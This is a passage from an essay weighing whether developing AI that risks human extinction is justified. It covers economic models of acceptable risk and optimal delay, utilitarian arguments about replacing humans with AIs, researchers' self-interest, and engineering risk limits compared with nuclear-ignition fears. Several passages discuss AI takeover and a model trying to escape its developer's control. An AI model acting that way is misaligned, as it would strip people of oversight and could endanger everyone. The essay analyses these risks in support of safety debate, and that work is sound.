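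Jones also points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to accept the risk, because they have more to gain from growth. By his first formula, with γ at 2 and a 1% annual risk, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about eleven years, at a total risk of 11%. Well-paid researchers therefore have a reason not to assume that everyone is as cautious as they are. But poor people's greater willingness to accept the risk supports building the AI only if the growth would reach them, which the model assumes.

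Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more pessimistic. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can, and they expect it to take over most important decisions. They find that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion would often prefer not to develop the technology. They say that only unbounded utility, meaning wellbeing without a ceiling, can overturn this result, though Jones's figures suggest that much longer lives could too. Even with unbounded utility, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to lower the risk, so the case for safety research is much less sensitive to these assumptions than the case for building.

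### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

When γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, and Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. The same problem arises with expected value in general, because a large enough prize can justify a gamble however small the chance of winning it.

Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You are almost sure he is lying, so he keeps raising the offer. If there is no limit to how good a reward can be, he can eventually name one so large that even a one in a trillion chance of it is worth more than your wallet, yet handing the wallet over seems foolish.

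The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the obvious response, ignoring very small probabilities, has a drawback. In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket that will give you one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. That sounds like a good trade. They then offer a hundred years for another small reduction in the chance that the ticket works, and so on. After 50,000 such trades, you have a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

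If you approve of every trade, Beckstead and Thomas would call you reckless. If you refuse one, you turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timid. You could also say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is worse than the first. You would then have to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

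Jones's ceiling on wellbeing is a form of timidity, which seems sensible for gains in money but is harder to defend for gains in people's lives. If each additional happy life also counts for less than the last, the importance of saving humanity depends on how many happy beings already live in distant galaxies, and that number seems irrelevant.

None of this gives anyone much reason to dismiss a 10% risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Those estimates may be wrong, but people don't normally treat a 10% risk as zero. The case for caution also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people, since a 10% chance of extinction already means 800 million expected deaths among people alive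 today. If the chance were one in a billion, the same calculation would give eight deaths, and extinction could dominate the decision only if those future people were counted too, which would bring in the astronomical numbers that make Pascal's mugging a problem.

The probabilities do become small again when one person decides what to do. Even if the overall risk is 10%, one engineer's resignation might reduce it by only one in a billion. Counting only people now alive, that would save eight lives on average, which is still a strong reason to resign by ordinary standards. Counting the 100 trillion future people of the earlier example, it would save 100,000, but an engineer who is suspicious of that number can still act on the smaller one.

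### Whether a future of AIs would be a loss

When Bostrom argues for putting safety before speed, he treats extinction as the end of everything valuable. That is fair if an asteroid kills all intelligent life on Earth. But an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself, and if it were conscious, its experiences might matter as much as ours would have.

AIs could replace humanity without causing an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. In 2002 he described an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential, in a passage quoted in Calamity Theory's *Endgame Philosophy*. If the AIs flourished, intelligent life from Earth would continue. People who define an existential catastrophe as human extinction would count the replacement as one, however well the AIs were doing.

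Matthew Barnett challenges the usual case for delaying AI on utilitarian grounds. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he observes that utilitarians aren't supposed to favour human preferences over anyone else's. If AIs have preferences that matter morally, a world full of satisfied AIs is a good one, and their preferences will probably be satisfied whether or not people first align them with human wishes. He concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral in utilitarian terms.

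Delay then looks much less attractive. It would deprive people alive now of the medicine and wealth that AI could bring. Its supposed benefit was to protect an astronomically valuable future, but if AIs would produce a future of about the same value, delay protects much less. Barnett argues that people who still want to delay must rely on a non-utilitarian assumption, such as a special concern for the survival of our own species.

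The best reply is that Barnett's conclusion follows only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. Suppose a future run by AIs would be worth 99.9% as much as one run by humans. If the future lasts a billion years, the missing thousandth is equivalent to a million years, so cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 10,000 years. A utilitarian who thinks the human future would be even slightly better therefore has a strong reason to wait.

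There are good reasons to expect a larger gap than that. Nobody knows whether AIs will be able to feel anything, and if they can, they might suffer. Some people care about the wellbeing of everyone, including AIs, and would use part of the future's resources to promote it. An unaligned AI might use those resources for something that benefits no one. A defender of Barnett could answer that most people spend their money on themselves and their families rather than on making the universe happier, so a human future might not be very good by utilitarian standards either. This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't evidence that an AI with unknown goals would do better.

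Barnett seems right about what motivates many people who want to delay AI. Few of these people would change their minds if someone proved that the machines that killed us would be very happy afterwards. They object to the deaths of the people they know and to the end of humanity, and a theory that treats humans as replaceable doesn't capture that objection.

### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians at AI companies

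On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that this kind of reasoning had become dangerous in practice. He warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe filled with blissful AIs, even if they didn't want humans to go extinct. In his example, the public votes to keep AIs' power limited and humans in control. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of a great deal of wellbeing might then release an AI capable of taking over, with no guarantee that people would survive.

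He is right that utilitarianism can lead there. A total utilitarian who was certain that AIs would be happier than people, and that the world had to choose between them, would have to choose the AIs. But his claim is also about what particular people might do, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Much of it concerns personal ties. Hendrycks reports that in 2016 Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Hendrycks adds that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to another of the movement's founders. These ties may explain how certain ideas reached the company, but they don't show that anyone there would accept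 the loss of humanity in exchange for happy machines. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior to humans. He doesn't present the figure as a survey result, and it covers AI professionals generally rather than the people who make decisions at frontier developers. Someone can also think AIs will be morally better than humans without being a utilitarian.

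The two people Hendrycks quotes on handing power to AIs have both worked at Forethought, a think tank, rather than at an AI company. Matthew Adelstein does argue for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

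There is better evidence that some influential people in the field are relaxed about human extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that extinction would be "OK" if humanity were really holding the universe back. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out with Elon Musk over the subject and called him a "specieist" for siding with humans. But Hendrycks classes both Sutton and Page as accelerationists, who welcome greater intelligence or evolutionary fitness, rather than as utilitarians, who want more happiness.

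Other observers describe such people as a minority. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies, says that a smaller group were indifferent to AIs running the future or even preferred it. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the technologist Jaron Lanier thinks few people want humans to "get out of the way" but that those who do hold very influential positions. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee listed the wish to see AI replace humanity among the industry's motives, after the belief that others will build it anyway and the desire to make money. None of these observers says how many of these people are utilitarians.

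Utilitarians have a good answer to Hendrycks as long as they remain uncertain about AI minds. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of his article, one commenter says that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing, may suffer, or may fail to create a flourishing future. Another points out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, since a misaligned system would pursue whatever goals it had. On this reasoning, a utilitarian should be as worried as anyone by Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

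Utilitarians also rarely have to choose between humans and AIs. Hendrycks mentions Bostrom's idea of reserving a small part of the future for humans, which would take almost nothing from the AIs. He replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to a plan to create trillions of blissful AIs. If people can't reliably arrange for humans to survive, they probably can't reliably arrange for AIs to be happy. Surviving humans could also create happy AIs later, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction.

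This answer makes the case for human survival depend on facts about AIs, and much of that case would disappear if researchers established that AIs were conscious and very happy. A utilitarian could then accept the conclusion and say that its unpopularity doesn't show it is wrong. As a commenter in the forum discussion notes, slave owners would also have disliked what impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing implied. People who can't accept the conclusion need some other moral principle.

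Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to, which would let humans care about AIs without agreeing to be replaced by them. But this also gives people less reason to care about human strangers. According to the forum discussion, the paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. A developer in San Francisco who reasoned this way could discount the danger to a farmer in Malawi, which is what critics of AI companies don't want.

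### Which assumptions change the answer

A team might put the chance of extinction from its next system at 10% and expect the system to bring 10% annual growth. By Jones's figures, the team should go ahead if γ is close to 1 and refuse if γ is 2. If the system would also double life expectancy, the team should go ahead at either value of γ. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead.

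Some of this disagreement is about moral questions that no experiment can settle: whether to count people who may never be born, whether an AI's happiness matters as much as a person's, how far to discount the future, and whether a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of killing everyone is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could lead to lower limits.

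Other assumptions are factual, including the probability of extinction, how much AI would increase growth and lengthen lives, whether AIs can feel, and how quickly other dangers threaten humanity. The choice of γ is partly factual and partly moral. Economists can estimate it from the risks people take with their own money and lives, but using that estimate to decide what risks to take with everyone else's is a moral decision.

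The team most needs to know how much safer the system would become if they waited. Bostrom's argument supports almost any delay that reduces the overall risk, and even Jones's most permissive assumptions about longer lives don't justify going ahead now if a short wait would make the system much safer. But if waiting would achieve nothing, someone who decides by expected value has no reason to wait, and may have to accept a risk of extinction that most people would find appalling.

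## The view that self-preservation is reason enough

The most direct way to set moral theory aside is to appeal to the researcher's own wish to live. Someone who thinks their work may kill them and everyone they love doesn't have to settle what counts as consent, or whether unborn people matter, before concluding that they should stop or slow down. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the work continues as planned, there is a serious chance that it will kill the researcher and everyone they love.
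2. Stopping or slowing the work would make that less likely.
3. The researcher wants these people to live more than they want anything the work would bring.
4. Therefore, the researcher should stop or slow the work.

The "should" in the last line is like the one in "if you want to catch the train, you should leave now". It is advice on how to get something a person already wants, and it doesn't apply to anyone who wants something else more. A researcher who would rather die having built a superintelligence than live without one can reject the third premise.

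A moral claim would not depend on the researcher's wishes or safety in this way. Suppose the danger were an engineered virus, and the company had vaccinated its staff and their families. The first premise would then be false. Self-preservation would give the researcher no reason to stop, even though billions of other people might still die. Anyone who thought it wrong to endanger those people would still think so just as firmly.

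### Making the case without future generations

The blogger Scott Alexander recommended something close to this argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He complained that people who worried about AI too often began with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, unaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they knew. He thought pointing this out would persuade more people than talking about their descendants in the year 30,000.

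Alexander agreed that longtermism could change a decision in theory. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options do equal good for people alive today, and only someone who also counts future generations has to prefer preventing the war. But he doubted that anyone would ever face such a neat choice.

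Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, made the same point with numbers. He thought that at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance of biological threats doing so, would be enough to justify working on both. Nanda called the usual discussion of moral philosophy "an unnecessary distraction". In the forum version, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, he wrote that he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and gave more weight to people now alive, but that this made almost no difference to what he did. Häggström cares about future generations, but he also has a more immediate worry. He is 58 and wonders whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

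None of them gives up ethics, however. Nanda said that the danger matters on most reasonable moral views, and Alexander counted the lives of strangers. Their posts show that someone can take the risk seriously without caring about the year 30,000, but not that they can do so without caring about anyone outside their own circle. The argument also does little to settle where someone should work. Nanda, who had just joined Anthropic to work on AI safety, could accept the first premise and still think that staying in the field was the best way to survive.

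In a comment on Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill warned that people who cared only about the present generation might notice how good AI could be for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and decide to speed up its development.

### When self-interest favours haste

Four years later, Bostrom (2026) worked through that reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, he observed, and without some great advance in medicine everyone else will die too. He therefore compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The passengers in Häggström's taxi lose five minutes if they refuse to jump the bridge, but a patient who refuses a necessary operation may lose the life it could have saved.

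Consider a person who has 40 years left to live and would have 1,000 if AI succeeded. If *x* is the chance that AI kills them immediately, building it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,000 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 96%. Bostrom's own figure is 1,400 years, the average lifespan of people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, and it raises the limit to 97%. Even if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

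This is a problem for the self-preservation argument. A researcher who has 40 years left and puts the chance of extinction at 10% would expect to gain years of life overall if success added more than about four and a half years to their life. Many people hope for more than that from AI. So even if the first premise is true and the researcher wants above all to stay alive, building AI may still be their best chance.

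But like Jones's formulas, this calculation assumes that people must launch AI now or never. When Bostrom lets them wait for AI to become safer, the best launch date depends on balancing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying during the wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The best delay is eight months. If the risk today were 10%, waiting a year would lower it by only one point, and more than 2% of people would die because of the wait, so it would be best to launch at once.

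The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short waits. Bostrom chose it because, held constant, it gives people 40 more years on average. But most people die late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. With that rate in his formula, the best delay increases from eight months to roughly a decade when the risk starts at 20%, and from nothing to about four years when it starts at 10%. A healthy 30-year-old researcher, whose chance of dying in a given year is nearer 0.1%, would benefit from waiting even longer. Bostrom notes that the young can accept a longer delay than the old or the sick.

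His results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The table gives his best launch times when the risk starts at 50%. In the second column, people value each year 3% less than the one before, and in the third, they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now.

| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
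| None | Now | Never | Now |
| 0.1% | Now | 142 years | Now |
| 1% | Now | 29 years | Now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Discounting matters because most of the promised years are so far away that few people consider them when making plans. At a 3% discount rate, the person who could gain 1,000 years should accept a risk of no more than about 44%, instead of 96%. The lower figure is still well above Hubinger's estimate.

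Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He adds that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

An earlier model supports the same conclusion. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because a technique that makes a launch safe enough for a selfish actor may lead them to launch sooner, at a risk that humanity as a whole should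 refuse.

### Objections to the promised years

The most obvious weakness is the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom conceded in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact number has little effect on his limit, which would still be 92% at 500 years. Whether a particular person would get the treatment at all matters much more. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. If someone would otherwise live another 40 years and thinks they have a one in ten chance of receiving the extra years, their expected lifespan after a successful launch falls from 1,000 years to 136. The risk they should accept then falls from 96% to 71%.

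A successful takeover by AI, or by the people who control it, could also leave survivors in a condition worse than death. Bostrom's calculation leaves this out, because its worst outcome is death. A person who gives such fates even a modest probability might want to avoid the gamble even though it would lengthen their life on average. Bostrom also admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. His later models include some risk aversion, but it changes most of his dates only moderately.

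Several commenters objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later) might work. Bostrom agreed that either would justify a longer wait. In his example, if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, since most of them would still be alive. But he never estimated how likely such an advance is, and that likelihood matters a great deal to a researcher in their twenties or thirties.

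Other critics said that people want more than a long life. Jan Kulveit pointed out that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complained that Bostrom never mentions consent, and proposed that developers should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still learn from an analysis of the risks.

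Caring even a little about later generations changes the result. A commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those who come after them. These people would wait 11 years, compared with eight months for a selfish person, and could still expect to live another thousand years. Concern for later generations is a good reason not to rush, as is Häggström's demand for consent, but neither is a self-interested reason. Both are objections to using self-preservation as the basis for the decision. Bostrom partly agrees, since he said he wouldn't defend his paper's narrow standpoint as the correct one.

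Another commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical policy that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen by lot, and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, just as it would if AI had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that he had never called such a risk acceptable, and that people who value equality have reason to dislike the lottery in particular. That seems right, but a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the two cases, or to find either horrifying.

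### One person's share of the danger

Even if the odds are bad enough, or the benefits doubtful enough, that everyone would be better off if the work stopped, a single researcher still has very little selfish reason to stop. Suppose one resignation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is a generous estimate for most employees. On average, that saves 8,000 of the people now alive. But the researcher's own chance of dying also falls by only one in a million, which gives someone with 40 years left to live an average of 21 more minutes.

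The contrast is starker in money. Alexander estimated that a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, and that an effective charity would need about $30 million to save that many. At the $250,000 that Jones gives as the American value of a year of life, 21 minutes of life are worth $10. If the researcher's job pays $500,000 a year more than the next best one, resigning would have to cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points to make up for the extra pay lost in the first year.

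The argument gets only slightly stronger if researchers also count the people they love. Someone who cares about ten relatives and friends as much as about themselves gains a little under four hours of life in total by stopping. The prospect of a longer life also adds little. A researcher who expects to live 1,000 years if AI goes well gains about nine hours by raising the chance of success by one in a million. In both cases, the argument's second premise is true, since stopping does reduce the danger. The third premise fails because a researcher who keeps working only has to want the salary more than a few hours of life, not more than their whole life.

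The argument is stronger for people with more power. If a chief executive could lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% by halting a project, they would gain four years of expected life, and most people would give up a lot of money for that. But people with this much control may also gain the most from going ahead. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons to hurry, and Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than money.

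If 10,000 researchers resigned together, and each resignation lowered the risk by one in a million, the total reduction would be one percentage point, which is worth nearly five months of life to each of them. Some might well give up a job for that. But once the others have promised to leave, any one of them can stay and lose only 21 minutes of life. A selfish researcher would therefore keep the promise only if breaking it carried a penalty, which would make it an enforced rule.

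A researcher who resigns can't assume that colleagues with the same beliefs will reason the same way and resign too. Coxon and Hubinger shared much the same fear and worked for the same company, but one left and the other stayed. A researcher who wants to decide for the whole group, knowing that the others may not follow, needs some reason to do their part anyway, such as fairness, which is a moral reason.

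The public could also pay researchers to stop. One cent from each person on earth would come to $80 million, far more than most salaries. But no one person's cent would determine whether the work went ahead, so selfish people would leave the payment to others, and the scheme would need a tax. Shame and reputation can restrain researchers without a law, but people feel ashamed of endangering strangers only where others already think it wrong.

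Self-preservation may still give a selfish researcher good reason to want a rule that stops everyone, including themselves, even when it gives them almost no reason to stop alone. They might also help bring the rule about if they had to give up very little to do so. Gaining 21 minutes of life is enough to justify spending five minutes signing a petition, but not losing a career.

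## The view that research should be held to engineering risk limits

Engineers who build reactors and airliners already work under rules that bind all of them, regardless of what each would choose to do. Some people want the same for AI. Before a training run or a release, a frontier developer would name the harm it fears, set a limit on the risk of that harm, and stop the work if its estimate exceeded the limit.

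A researcher can follow a rule like this without a theory of consent, an opinion about unborn generations or an unusual fear of death. An aircraft engineer who feels sure that a part is safe still can't install it until she has shown that it meets the standard, even if the airline is losing money while it waits. The limit has to be set before the risk is estimated, because a company that sets it afterward can always choose one slightly higher than the estimate.

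### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can react and release a lot of energy if they collide hard enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed and went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled looking at the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely", in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

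Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in report LA-602, which stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. They asked whether a patch of burning air could heat the air next to it enough to keep the reaction going. When nitrogen nuclei react, fragments fly out and warm whatever they hit. But at such temperatures electrons have come loose from their atoms, and these free electrons take energy from the nuclei and radiate it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The fire can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the electrons lose it.

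Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at these energies, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every close collision set off a reaction, that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, and that the fragments deposited all their energy where the reaction occurred. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material burning with perfect efficiency, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, light would also collide with the hot electrons and carry off more energy, through an effect that Compton had discovered.

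The three physicists admitted a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They also thought that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They asked for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, so nobody could have ignored that request at the first nuclear test in July 1945, although physicists had already done calculations on the question by then.

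LA-602 gives a safety margin rather than a probability that the world will end. A margin is in some ways better, because the physicists didn't have to know how reactive nitrogen was once they had shown that even an exaggerated figure was safe. A similar argument for AI would show that a model is too weak to escape its developer's control even if it tries as hard as it can, so nobody would have to estimate whether it will try. But this works only for fairly weak models. For stronger ones, no one has an equation that compares a model's abilities with its safeguards the way LA-602 compares energy gains with losses.

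### Compton's odds and the "Compton constant"

The famous odds come from a 1959 article about the episode by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage Inside Science quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was "more than approximately three in one million". Calculation then put the chance slightly lower.

Three in a million was therefore his limit, and the estimate fell just below it. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give the figure as one in three million. Buck's own words support three in a million, which is nine times as large. For the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 deaths on average, and one in three million to about 800.

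Compton may never have used either number. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When another scientist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also told Horgan that Compton had gone on worrying and had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton supposedly held the project to a limit without seeing the calculations that would have shown whether the project met it.

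Bethe was right about the physics, but he had once been less dismissive of people who asked. Bethe (1946) called the concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination. By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. In 2025 he called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, before they release such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. The Guardian reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

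The name of Tegmark's constant is slightly misleading. The constant is an estimate of the risk, whereas Buck's three in a million was a limit on it. The estimate also varies with what a company builds and how well the company guards it. A company could calculate the figure, publish it and carry on, but if the figure were 1%, the company would find it hard to avoid explaining why it was going ahead.

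### How low a limit should be

Regulators already use numerical limits for several dangerous technologies. The table lists some of them alongside Compton's reported limit and two proposed for AI.

| Activity | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor | Serious damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US federal dam | Failure of the dam | 1 in 10,000 per year, or less if many people would die |
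| Airliner | Catastrophe from one kind of system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| First atomic bomb (Compton, according to Buck) | Destruction of the earth | 3 in a million |
| AI (Hendrycks) | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 per century |
| AI (Aaronson) | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 50, accepted once |

These figures cover very different harms. A reactor can suffer serious core damage without killing anyone. If 400 reactors each ran exactly at the American limit, one of them would suffer such damage about every 25 years, and the world would cope. The same rate would be intolerable for human extinction, so borrowing the reactor figure for AI would make little sense.

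Aviation is a better model for deriving a limit. Regulators started with past accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flying hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators decided that new airliners should do no worse, which allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that allowance. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but the method starts from the total risk that regulators will accept.

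Dam engineers go further and lower the limit as the possible death toll rises. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, aims to keep a dam's expected death toll below 0.001 a year. A dam whose failure would kill 100 people should therefore have no more than a one in 100,000 chance of failing each year. For eight billion people, the same rule would set the annual limit at one in eight trillion. No test could show that an AI model met that limit, and the Bureau didn't design its guideline for extinction.

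Dan Hendrycks's limit of a 0.001% chance of catastrophe per century looks strict next to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, but lenient next to the Bureau's limit for dams. Spread evenly, it allows a one in ten million chance of catastrophe each year. If the catastrophe is extinction, that averages 800 deaths a year, which is 800,000 times what the Bureau will accept from one dam.

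Scott Aaronson's limit is far higher, but it applies to a hypothetical trade. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety research at OpenAI at the time, said his own might be as high as 0.02. With eight billion people at risk, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

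Some readers took Aaronson's 2% limit for his estimate of the danger. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished the two and put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at around 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". But an estimate right at the limit leaves no margin for error, and this one was too weakly supported to meet the standard for certifying a bridge. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends would find sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would.

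Aaronson also gives a good reason not to make limits as strict as possible. He argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s drove up its cost by demanding ever more safety, which led countries to burn more fossil fuel. A risk limit for reactors doesn't count deaths from coal smoke that building the reactor would have prevented. An AI limit would likewise leave out patients who die during a delay. Supporters of limits accept this drawback, partly because a company might sincerely overestimate the benefits of a dangerous release.

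### Adding up the risk of many releases

Suppose each release of a new model carries a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, and each chance is independent of the others, like separate spins of a roulette wheel. Humanity then gets through *n* releases with probability

0.98ⁿ

which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. If companies between them made ten such releases a year, the odds of having avoided catastrophe would fall below even in three and a half years. After 100 releases, they would be about 13%.

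Aaronson was willing to run a 2% risk once, for an enormous prize. He never proposed accepting that risk with each release, and someone who takes such a gamble once can consistently refuse to repeat it for every new chatbot. The calculation is a reason not to use his number as a standard for approving models.

The chances may not be independent. Countries have exploded roughly 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. If each had carried a separate three in a million chance of igniting it, the total risk would have been about 0.15%. But the physicists were uncertain about a fact of nature, namely whether a bomb of a given size could ignite the air. After one had failed to, there was little reason to fear another like it. Similarly, if there is a 2% chance that a company's training method produces models that turn against people, and the company uses the method 35 times, the total risk might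 stay close to 2%.

That comparison is reassuring only while the models stay much the same, but companies keep making them more capable. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. Suppose the first release carries a risk of 0.1% and the risk doubles with each one after it. Eight releases then carry a total risk of 23%, about half of which comes from the last. The first four would each fall below a 1% limit, and by then the company might trust its method. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the company learns from small failures and makes later models safer.

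The remedy is to set the total allowed risk first and then divide it, as the aviation regulators did. Under Hendrycks's limit, 1,000 releases in a century could carry an average risk of one in 100 million each. But five companies can't each use the whole allowance, so someone has to divide it among them and make a company wait if its model would exceed its share, which no company can do by itself.

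### Whether risk management can bring opponents together

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend ordinary risk management partly because it might help AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, cooperate with AI safety researchers, who worry about extinction. The two groups distrust each other, and many AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now.

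Sætra and Danaher compare this with a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about the business's long-term survival. A competent board would plan for both dangers instead of making the executives fight over which was real. For AI, they suggest charting every harm by likelihood and impact, and matching the effort to the risk. In their illustration, runaway AI that causes extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact.

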